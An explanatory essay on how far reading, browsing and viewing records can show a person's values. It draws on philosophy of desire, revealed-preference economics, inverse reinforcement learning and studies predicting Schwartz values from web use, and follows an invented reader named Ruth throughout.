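# Inferring a person's values from their reading and media habits

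## What a value is, and what would count as evidence of one

Inferring a person's values from their reading and media habits means using records of what they read, watched, borrowed or clicked to draw conclusions about what they consider important in life. Social media companies do something close to this when they rank posts. Psychologists do it with large collections of online text, and developers of AI assistants want to do it so that an assistant can advise a person or act in their place. These records are called traces, and a trace is any record that behaviour leaves behind, such as a page view, a click, the time spent on a video, a follow or a library loan. How good traces are as evidence of values depends on what a value is, and several things closely related to values leave much the same traces.

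In March, Ruth, an invented reader, opened 38 articles on her local newspaper's website, 11 of them about a plan to house asylum seekers in an empty hotel. She also borrowed a history of the Quakers and a vegetarian cookbook from the library. On the night of the 19th, she watched video tours of luxury yachts from 11.40 pm until 2.10 am.

Ruth may care about refugees, or she may equally be afraid of them, own the café next to the hotel, or work for the council and have to follow the story. A pacifist, a convert or someone tracing a great-grandmother might read the Quaker book. People borrow vegetarian cookbooks because they object to slaughter, because a doctor has frightened them, or because a vegetarian daughter is coming to stay. Ruth may have watched the yacht videos because she dreams of being rich, because she despises the rich, or because she couldn't sleep and one video followed another.

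### Values and their neighbours

A value is a lasting standard that a person endorses on reflection and uses to judge options across situations. Someone who values fairness looks for it in a tax law, a family will and a referee's decisions. This breadth distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which concern specific actions or situations. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) take this distinction from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*.

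A preference is a ranking of one option over another. It may last only a minute, and the person need not approve of it. For example, at one in the morning Ruth preferred looking at another yacht to sleeping. A taste is a liking for a kind of experience, without any thought that the liking is right or should guide anything. An interest is a readiness to pay attention to a subject, whatever one thinks of it. To believe something is to accept it as true.

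A person's values, tastes, interests and beliefs can vary separately. A man who gave up meat on principle may still miss lamb, while his neighbour avoids meat out of disgust and has never thought about farms. A historian can study fascism for thirty years out of interest, without any sympathy for it. Two parents who care equally about their children's health may make different decisions about a vaccine if only one of them believes it is safe. Two councillors may agree on every forecast of what a hotel would cost and still vote on opposite sides because they value different things.

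### Wanting something and standing behind the want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" introduced the standard vocabulary for the gap between what moves people and what they endorse. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, as when someone wishes they wanted to exercise. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition as wanting a given desire to be one's will.

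Frankfurt compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refuse it, and sides with the wish to refuse. The "wanton" addict has the same two desires but, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, no preference between them. If both give in, their purchase records are identical, although only the unwilling addict has acted against the desire they side with. Traces like these record the will in Sider's sense, which is the desire a person acts on.

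In the 1975 essay "Free Agency", Gary Watson replied to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person with more authority than the desire it is about. Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth doing. A person can have a desire without making that judgement, as in Watson's example of a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath but sees nothing to be said for doing so. On this account, people mostly evaluate courses of action and only rarely their own desires. Ruth, for example, asks herself whether the hotel plan is decent, but seldom asks which desires she would like to have about it.

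Watson's version fits the definition of a value as a standard for judging options better than Frankfurt's does, though Watson conceded in 1987 that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they do not judge best. For the use of traces, this dispute matters less than the philosophers' shared view that a person can act, even repeatedly, on a desire that is no guide to what they value. A purchase record includes what the unwilling addict buys, even though Frankfurt denies that the addict's will is free.

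### Sen against revealed preference

Economists had tried to do without such distinctions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from observable choices, because nobody can observe utility, the satisfaction that earlier economists took people to maximise. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) sets out the central axiom of this approach, known as revealed preference theory. If a person could have chosen either x or y and took x, then they do not prefer y to x. If the person chooses consistently, an economist who observes enough choices can work out their whole ranking of the options without asking them anything. A stated preference, by contrast, is what a person says they want when asked.

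Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that inferring preferences from choices assumes people act only from self-interest, when they also keep promises and follow moral or religious rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. Two prisoners with a strict moral code may both stay silent, even though each would still prefer the shorter sentence that betrayal would bring. They merely "behave as if they are maximizing a different welfare function", as Sen puts it in a passage quoted by Silva-Leander, and an observer who inferred their preferences from their conduct alone would credit them with wishes they do not have.

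Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" called the missing motive "commitment". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) contrasts it with sympathy. If knowing about torture makes someone ill, their efforts to stop it come from sympathy. If they feel no worse but think torture wrong and act anyway, they act from commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose the option they like less. To allow for this, Sen proposed ranking preference rankings themselves. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" ranks preferring lentils above preferring lamb, and may order the lentils for that reason alone. Sen held that "the mere observation of actual choices" could not show how much behaviour commitment explains, and that researchers would also need introspection and discussion.

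Sen (1993) later attacked even the requirement of consistency, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. Suppose a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but takes one when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, but anyone who knows about manners would see no contradiction.

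Silva-Leander works out how much of the axiom still holds if a person has two rankings, one for what suits them and one for what they think right, and takes both options when the rankings conflict. Someone who takes x and leaves y then has at least one ranking that puts x ahead and none that puts y ahead. The choice doesn't show which ranking explains it, and without further information Silva-Leander treats the two explanations as equally probable. Ruth's cookbook is therefore equally likely to reflect taste or principle. Even that conclusion is too strong, because people who give in to temptation generally do not take both options. They take the yachts and leave the sleep, so their record looks like that of someone who felt no conflict.

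### The economists' reply

Among defenders of revealed preference, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the bluntest answer in 2008. They argued that economic models exist to explain choices, so a theory built on evidence about minds adds nothing unless it predicts new choices, and then choices can test it. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Beck, a critic of the view, lists other advantages that its defenders claim. They say an economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice need not wait for psychologists to agree on how people decide, and can apply one theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

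Belief poses the hardest problem for theorists who treat preferences as a matter of behaviour. Beck discusses an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict poorly what Sam eats next. Thoma (2020) accepts part of this point in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, arguing that the theorist must consult the agent's mind to describe the options but can still treat the preference itself as a matter of behaviour. Beck doubts that this defence achieves much, because an economist can treat preferences as mental states, defined by their role in producing choices, and still ignore the psychological detail.

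The economists' reply is reasonable for forecasting Ruth's next click, since her past clicks may be all the forecast needs. It is much less useful for learning what she stands for. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) separates two meanings of "actions reveal preferences". A man who joins a riot against the government shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not, but not that he wants a new government, since he may have thought it dangerous to stay out of it. Ruth's eleven articles show, just as trivially, that she opened an article eleven times.

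In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Rubinstein and Salant raise the same difficulty from inside the theory. They imagine someone who is handed two candidates' files, ignores the contents, and picks A because that file lay on top. An observer who infers a high opinion of A is wrong. They also imagine a person who chooses consistently but, through some fault or bad rule of thumb, reliably picks what makes them least happy. The choices fit a preference ranking perfectly, but it is the reverse of the person's own. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists who make claims about welfare cannot avoid referring to mental preferences. The same must hold for a system that claims to serve a person.

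### Brown on recommender systems

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) applies Sen's argument to the algorithms that choose what people see online. Brown argues that social media recommenders frustrate their users' second-order desires by design, because they depend on clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which correlate poorly with those desires.

Brown's main example is a user who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. Or the video may only have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two kinds, prefer the kind they skipped, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. The user may also have hate-watched the video, or not watched it at all because their spouse started talking. The system logs the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown adds that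 looking at something flashy for a few seconds is hardly a decision, which makes such traces weaker evidence than the choices Sen was writing about.

Brown also reproduces a simplified version of the formula a platform might use to score a post. It adds the probability of a like, three times the probability of a comment, ten times the probability of a share and four times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. A furious comment raises the score as much as a grateful one. Engineers call this formula a "value model", which is an unfortunate name because the formula represents what people are likely to do with a post. In the sense that matters for inferring values, a value model represents what a person values, and a system uses it to predict, advise or act for them.

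The argument is strong against inferences from any single trace but weaker against inferences from long records. Brown moves rather quickly from the claim that behavioural signals track second-order desires poorly to the claim that nobody can infer those desires from them. Six explanations fit one twelve-second view, but far fewer fit a year in which someone searched for such videos by name, saved them and came back to them. Brown also discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the systems were responding to her behaviour, which Brown notes a user cannot verify, then that behaviour carried real information about her attractions. Attraction is a first-order matter, though, and House still had to work out what to make of it, which fits Brown's thesis well.

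### Why learn values from behaviour at all

Brown's remedy is to ask people, through surveys or conversational recommenders. But Brown acknowledges that many users see little point in the controls platforms already offer and don't use them.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, face the same problem on a larger scale. People cannot list everything they care about, and they notice much of it only when something violates it. An instruction that leaves out one important thing can go badly wrong when a capable system carries it out, as King Midas found when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* therefore proposes machines that begin uncertain about what people want and learn it largely by observing what people do.

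Behaviour is also plentiful. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues assembled more than 525 million words by some 182,000 people, far more than any survey team could collect by asking. They point out that using existing text avoids several known faults of questionnaires, including tired respondents and experimenter influence. These advantages explain why people keep trying to infer values from behaviour, but they don't make behaviour good evidence of values.

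### Schwartz's ten values and the usual yardstick

To test an inference about values, a researcher needs some independent measure of them. Most use the theory that Schwartz published in 1992, which defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. The theory names ten of them:

- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, which Schwartz groups as openness to change
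- achievement and power, or self-enhancement
- security, conformity and tradition, or conservation
- benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), or self-transcendence

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, and people tend to pursue them together. Values on opposite sides conflict, so an act that serves universalism will often work against power. A refined version from 2012 divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Most people regard all ten as desirable but rank them differently, so we learn almost nothing from hearing that Ruth values security unless we also know what she would give up for it.

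The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the ranking indirectly, without needing to use the word "value". Respondents read short descriptions of people's goals, such as someone who thinks it is important to be creative and do things their own way, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Researchers average the answers for each value, then usually subtract the respondent's average over all the items, because some people agree with everything. If Ruth averages 5.2 on universalism, 4.6 on security and 4.4 overall, her adjusted scores are 0.8 for universalism and 0.2 for security, which puts universalism well ahead.

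Schwartz's theory also helps explain why single acts are such poor indicators of a person's values. Skimina and colleagues, including Schwartz, distinguish value traits, which are what is important to a person in general, from value states, which are what is important to them during a particular act. They asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how much various values had mattered while they did it. A person can hold a value firmly and have no occasion to act on it all afternoon. A trace comes from one act, so at best it reflects a state, and the trait shows only in patterns over many occasions.

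Skimina and colleagues also describe acts that some people perform out of one value and others out of its opposite. Across a whole population the two groups cancel out, and the act appears unrelated to values. Reading about asylum seekers may well be one of these acts, since some people would do it out of universalism and others out of a concern for security.

### What it means for a measure to be valid

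Psychologists usually call a measure valid to the extent that evidence and theory support a given interpretation of its scores, so a measure can be valid for one use and not for another. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 for a stricter definition, under which the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Reliability, by contrast, requires only that a measure give consistent results. A count of Ruth's articles about the hotel could be very steady from month to month and a valid measure of her interest in the subject, but worthless as a measure of her compassion.

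Researchers test a measure's validity by checking whether its scores relate to other things as theory predicts. Ponizovskiy and colleagues counted value-laden words in people's writing and compared the counts with the same people's questionnaire answers, finding small to moderate correlations for seven of the ten values. They also found that the counts for different values related to one another in roughly the circular pattern, and that the scores varied with age, gender and politics mostly as expected. A value model built on reading records needs similar tests before anyone relies on it.

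The questionnaire is an imperfect standard for such tests because it records stated preferences, and people can flatter themselves or misjudge what they would do. A value model that agreed with it perfectly would have captured how people describe themselves. That description is still closer to what they endorse on reflection than a viewing log is, because people have to consider what matters to them when they answer the questions, which they don't have to do when they watch a video.

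A single trace is evidence for a value only if people who hold that value are more likely to leave it than people who do not. Ruth's eleven articles are good evidence that she is interested in the hotel, but they are not evidence of compassion rather than fear if a frightened reader would have opened the same eleven.

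## The steps from a reading record to a claim about values

Anyone who concludes from Ruth's eleven articles that she cares about refugees is making several assumptions, and each can fail separately. For example, an argument needs five premises to get from the fact that someone opened a single article from Ruth's account on 11 March to the conclusion that Ruth holds the value Schwartz calls universalism.

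1. Ruth produced the trace. A shared account breaks this premise, since her husband may have been reading on the family tablet.
2. Ruth chose the item. An automatic feed breaks it. Ruth may have picked the first yacht video on the 19th, but the site could have started the next twenty by itself.
3. She chose it because she liked it or agreed with it. Hostility breaks this one, as when someone opens a column in order to be angry with the columnist.
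4. The liking expresses a value. Curiosity breaks it. Ruth may thoroughly enjoy reading about the hotel because she likes to know what is going on in town.
5. The value is stable. A passing mood breaks it. A reader who has just seen a film about a shipwreck may care a great deal about refugees until the weekend.

A company can often check the second premise from its logs, which record whether a video started automatically. It can at least look for signs of a second user. The third and fourth premises concern Ruth's reasons, which are not in any log.

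If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. This differs from the probability that Ruth holds the value, because she may be devoted to refugees even if a premise is false. If her husband opened the article, for example, it no longer supports the conclusion, but she may still hold the value. To estimate the probability that she does, we need to know how common the value is and how often people without it leave the same trace.

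### What one reading is worth

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. If V means that a person holds the value and T that they left the trace, then

P(V given T) = P(T given V) × P(V) ÷ [P(T given V) × P(V) + P(T given not V) × P(not V)]

Suppose 20% of the 1,000 adults in a town hold a certain value. If 30% of those 200 people read a particular magazine, and 10% of the other 800 do, then the magazine has 60 readers who hold the value and 80 who don't. Learning that someone reads the magazine therefore raises the probability that they hold the value from 20% to 60 in 140, or about 43%.

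The likelihood ratio is the reading rate among people who hold the value divided by the rate among everyone else. Here it is 30% over 10%, or 3. It measures how strong the evidence is, regardless of how common the value is. Before we know what a person reads, the odds that they hold the value are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is the same 43%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

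Now suppose the magazine also attracts hostile and curious readers, so that 20% of people without the value read it. People who hold the value still read it at the same rate, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. Of the 220 readers, the same 60 hold the value, so reading the magazine raises the probability that someone holds it only from 20% to about 27%. If hostile and curious readers raised the rate among non-holders to 35%, reading the magazine would become evidence against the value, and the probability would fall to about 18%.

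Not reading the magazine is also weak evidence that someone doesn't hold the value. In the original example, a person who doesn't read the magazine still has a 16% chance of holding the value, because most people who hold the value don't read the magazine.

The other false premises weaken the evidence in much the same way, by bringing the reading rates of people with and without the value closer together. If a feed shows everyone the same story, both rates go up. If spouses share accounts, some of the reading by people who don't hold the value is recorded under people who do, and vice versa.

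### Ten articles with one cause

Treating each reading in a long record as independent evidence can make weak traces seem stronger than they are. On that assumption, ten readings with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3^10, or 59,049, which raises the probability from 20% to above 99.99%. Even with a ratio of 1.5 each, ten readings raise it to about 94%.

This multiplication is correct only if the readings are independent once we know whether the person holds the value. Among holders, having read one article must not make someone more likely to have read another, and the same must be true among non-holders. Reading records almost never meet this condition. Suppose that 30% of holders and 10% of non-holders subscribe to the magazine, and that subscribers read all ten articles in an issue whatever their values. One article is then enough to show that a person subscribes,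 so the other nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 43%.

Most real records lie in between. If each article after the first is slightly more likely (a ratio of 1.1) to come from a subscriber who holds the value, the probability that the subscriber holds it rises after ten articles, but only to about 64%.

Ruth read all eleven articles because of one hotel and watched the yacht videos because of one sleepless night. She chose the library book about the Quakers separately, in a different place, so it may well add more evidence about her values than a twelfth article about the hotel would. It is still only a little evidence, because people borrow such books for many reasons.

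### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have a general method for this kind of inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a score its designers define. In chess, a win might score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

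The method needs a description of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them and what each action leads to. It also needs an assumption about how people choose. Most researchers assume that people usually take the better option but sometimes make random errors, which become rarer as the difference between the options grows. The program then searches for the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. In the Bayesian version set out by the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, each candidate reward begins with some probability, and the program multiplies it by the probability of each action under that reward. This is the same multiplication as with the ten articles, and it is safe only if the description of Ruth's situation includes whatever her actions have in common, such as her owning the café next door.

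The method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Rawat and Rust also describe an application to reading. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serial fiction, who either paid for the next chapter or gave up. They fed the chapters' text into the model and measured the reward for reading on relative to the reward for leaving, which they fixed at zero. They then used the estimates to compare pricing policies, and concluded that a publisher earns more by giving away weak episodes and charging for gripping ones. A publisher can set prices this way knowing only how much readers want the next chapter, without knowing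 whether they admire the hero's loyalty or just want to find out what happens next.

Even when the assumption about choice is right, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that one can always use the frequency of each action alone to construct a reward that fits the record perfectly. Suppose Ruth reads dull planning documents because she wants to speak at the council's public meeting. A reward built from frequencies would imply that she likes the documents themselves. It would fit her reading in March exactly, but wrongly predict that she would keep reading them after the council cancelled the meeting. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model leaves out part of a person's situation, the estimated reward can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints. A reader who can't afford a subscription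 may therefore look like one who dislikes the newspaper.

One remedy is to watch people in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, after seeing someone act in two environments that work differently enough. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions.

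### Behaviour fits too many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It treats a person as a combination of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

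Here are four accounts of Ruth that fit her behaviour equally well:

- She wants refugees to be treated decently, reads about the hotel for that reason, and sometimes loses a night to yacht videos because she is tired and weak-willed.
- She wants nothing at all, and would behave exactly as she does whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to perform each of the actions she in fact performs, and succeeds every time.
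- She hates performing each of those actions, and always does what she hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help. If an assistant acts on its guess about the reward, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward it can't rule out.

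When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure the last three accounts of Ruth are very simple, since each takes only a line or two of code once the program contains a description of her behaviour. A sensible account needs much more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects her. That strength can vary with the item, as in an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, where an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

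This part of the argument is weaker than the rest and is offered as a conjecture. Human values and biases are certainly complicated, so a sensible account of Ruth must be long. But a full description of her behaviour would also be long, and the shortest one might explain it in terms of her values.

A second argument doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both halves of the sensible account gives a version in which Ruth wants refugees to be treated badly and is consistently incompetent at bringing it about. This version predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so preferring the simpler account doesn't show whether Ruth is compassionate or the opposite.

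People still judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are not learned from observation. One might be that nobody consistently does the opposite of what they want, which rules out the hypothesis that Ruth is malevolent but incompetent. Other assumptions are harder to agree on. Whether her night with the yachts was a lapse or a treat depends on whether we assume that people want to sleep at one in the morning or that adults know how to enjoy themselves.

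The problem arises even when people act rationally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a hand that only four tens can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think he probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the tens. The call is sensible in both cases, but she wants opposite things and believes different things about Bob's cards. Two people who open the same newspaper column can differ in the same way, one hoping to see the hotel plan defended and the other hoping to see its defenders embarrass themselves.

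### Models that predict well for the wrong reasons

In practice, researchers make assumptions about how people choose, and these assumptions may be wrong, a problem called misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses the three models of choice in common use and concludes that the real connection between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them.

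Steinhardt and Evans describe the errors that result when a model is wrong about what a person knows, can do or is planning. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a program built on the assumption that people know the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a program that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords likes resetting them.

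They also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last. Two programs used the same nine days of behavior to estimate how much she cared about the paper. The first assumed that she chose rationally apart from random errors. After six days it put the probability that she didn't care close to 100%, and when she finally wrote the paper, its estimate of how much she cared rose only slightly above its starting point. The second allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

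Better predictions don't necessarily fix this. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A program based on the assumption that they enjoy boring work will be right 99% of the time. A program that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the plan unfolds would make it score worse than the first program, which is based on a completely wrong view of the person.

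This error is especially likely with reading records because so much reading is preparation for something else. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia most days for a class. Internet companies record the reading, but they are much less likely to record the exam or internship the student was working towards. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that the student simply likes reading Wikipedia.

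Their last example is Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, yet most people would hesitate to accept it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that "predicting human actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values". However, they say that if people choose more in keeping with their values when they take time, consult others or try the options first, choices made that way are better evidence of those values. People rarely do any of these things before they click.

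All these examples assume that the person's way of behaving stays the same while the program watches. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier researchers who tried to model human uncertainty and error made the same assumption. It fits reading poorly, because people read partly to change their minds. Ruth, for example, could have been afraid of the hotel at the start of March and in favour of it by the end.

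### The smart pantry

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that the trouble begins with what engineers ask their programs to do. They imagine a smart pantry, designed to please its owner, that tracks what the owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has been limiting the habit by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because these disappear quickly, the pantry orders large bags and keeps ordering them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but doesn't account for the owner's wish to eat fewer Doritos.

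Kleinberg and colleagues call inferring what people want from their clicks an inversion problem, because the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine commander receives only the times at which echoes return and needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. More echoes would not help without the physics. Similarly, they argue, more clicks improve predictions of clicking, but a program needs a psychological theory to infer what people want.

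The comparison with physics is helpful, but it makes psychology look more precise than it is. Physicists know the speed of sound in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that psychologists mostly know an effect's direction but seldom its size, and that nobody has yet built the formal tools inversion would require.

### What better assumptions and other data can do

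None of these researchers thinks the task is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a partial correction can be valuable. For example, people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Once researchers had measured this habit with eye tracking, engineers could correct for it and improve the rankings without understanding much else about what searchers were thinking.

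Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume that a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If the last item was tempting enough, the impulsive self moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the item tempts the impulsive self to continue with probability p. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items but consumes 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

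If q and p are both 0.8, the user wants five videos and watches nine. Another user, for whom q is about 0.89 and p is zero, wants nine and watches nine. Their average sessions are equally long, so the platform needs other data to tell them apart. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether those who have long sessions also come back often. It could insert a suggested break and see who leaves at once, because a user who was only hooked is likely to go when the thoughtful self gets a chance to decide. It could also turn on autoplay, and if viewing of celebrity gossip then rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more compulsive of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that such conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of what a break or autoplay does to people, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

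The first choice in a session can also be better evidence of what a person wants than the session's length. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a listener who wants calm music for work chooses the first track, autoplay supplies the rest, and impulse determines how long the listener lets it run. The first choice is still imperfect evidence, because someone who knows how the system learns may avoid things they enjoy to influence what it plays next.

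These methods would help with Ruth's yacht videos. If she had searched for the first one, gone back for more on other nights and ignored the suggested breaks, a lapse would be a less likely explanation. The methods help much less with the hotel. Separating impulse from deliberation addresses the second premise, that Ruth chose what she read, and makes a passing mood easier to detect. It doesn't address the third, that she chose it because she liked it or agreed with it. The two-self model can't distinguish an admirer from someone who reads an opponent's column every morning to keep track of the other side, because both read it deliberately, return without prompting, and would say in a survey that the time was well spent.

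A longer, more varied reading record would narrow the possibilities somewhat. If Ruth also reads about refugee camps in other countries, she is probably not just worried about her café. If she stops reading about the subject on the day the council drops the plan, she is probably worried only about her café. But people who fear immigration also read about it in other countries, so varied reading shows that her interest is broad without showing whether she supports or opposes immigration.

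Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of people what they want and applying the answers to others with similar records. Suppose a newspaper surveyed readers who had opened at least ten articles about the hotel, and found that 55% had read them mainly out of concern for refugees and 45% mainly out of fear. The newspaper could then reasonably estimate a 55% chance that Ruth read them mainly out of concern, but this would predict her motive only slightly better than a random guess.

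A donation could be stronger evidence than a reading record. If 4% of the concerned readers had given money to a refugee charity, against 0.2% of the fearful ones, a donation would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the probability that Ruth was concerned from 55% to 96%. But 96% of the concerned readers would have made no donation, and the absence of one would lower the probability only from 55% to 54%.

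## How well media records predict the values people report

The reading and donation rates in these examples are fictional. To find out how strong real records are as evidence, researchers have tested whether a program can predict people's questionnaire answers from their records alone.

In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) predicted Schwartz's values from people's web and app use. A marketing company recruited 7,633 people who resembled the US population in education, income and region, but included too few adults under 25. Participants answered Schwartz's questionnaire and another on moral foundations, five concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others believe underlie moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For a month, 5,008 of them let the researchers log the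 websites they visited on a computer. The other 2,625 shared the websites and apps they used on their phones.

For each value, Kalimeri and colleagues split the participants at the median into a high half and a low half. They trained a program on four-fifths of the people, using how often each person visited each site or used each app, and had it predict which half each of the remaining people belonged to. They repeated this until everyone had been in the test group once.

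They report the results as AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one person at random from the high half and one from the low half. The AUROC is the probability that the program gives the first person the higher score. Guessing produces 0.5, and a perfect program would reach 1.

Conservation, the group of values that includes security, conformity and tradition, scored 0.63. Among the ten separate values, universalism scored highest at 0.62 and benevolence lowest at 0.56. The moral foundations ranged from 0.58 for fairness to 0.67 for purity. Gender (0.90), ethnicity (0.74) and age (0.71) were easier to predict, but education (0.59) and income (0.60) were about as hard to predict as values.

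Each figure is the best result from four kinds of input: computer browsing, phone browsing, apps, and the last two combined. Choosing the best after seeing all four makes the predictions look slightly better than they are. For universalism, for example, the figure comes from apps, while computer browsing, which is closer to a reading record, gave 0.59.

### What 0.62 means for one person

Comparing two people is easier than judging one, because we already know that one of the pair is high and the other low. To see how often the program would judge a single person correctly, suppose that the scores in each half follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Then

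share of people sorted correctly = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.62, Φ⁻¹ is 0.305. Dividing by √2 gives 0.216, and Φ(0.216) is 0.585. The program would therefore be right about 59% of people, when tossing a coin would be right about 50%. The same calculation gives 54% for benevolence and 82% for gender.

Based on a whole month of phone use, 59% of people who are high on universalism get a verdict of "high", as do 41% of people who are low. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 20 for the fictional donation to a refugee charity.

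The program's most extreme scores are only slightly more reliable. Under the same assumptions, about 71% of the people with the top 5% of scores for universalism really are in the high half.

These figures are low partly because the median split treats people just above and just below the median as opposites, even though they gave nearly the same answers. The program would do better with people who differ sharply. A similar calculation suggests that it would correctly rank someone in the top tenth on the questionnaire above someone in the bottom tenth about 75% of the time.

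### Site names without pages

To protect privacy, Kalimeri and colleagues stored only the names of websites. Such a record would show Ruth's 38 articles as 38 visits to her local newspaper, just like the visits of a neighbour who reads only the football reports. It would omit the hotel, and also the yachts, because her night of videos would appear only as time on a video site.

Some of the most useful predictors were odd. On phones, using the YouTube app predicted higher scores for both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Using the Twitter app predicted lower universalism, while using Twitter's website predicted higher universalism. These patterns are hard to explain by people's values, and some of the associations are probably chance.

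More data of the same kind might not have helped much. When Kalimeri and colleagues varied the number of sites per person, the scores mostly levelled off after about 40 sites. They suspect that people express values on particular occasions, and more clearly in what they say than in which sites they visit. They also acknowledge that participants may have browsed differently because they knew they were being logged.

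### Predicting readers from the text they read

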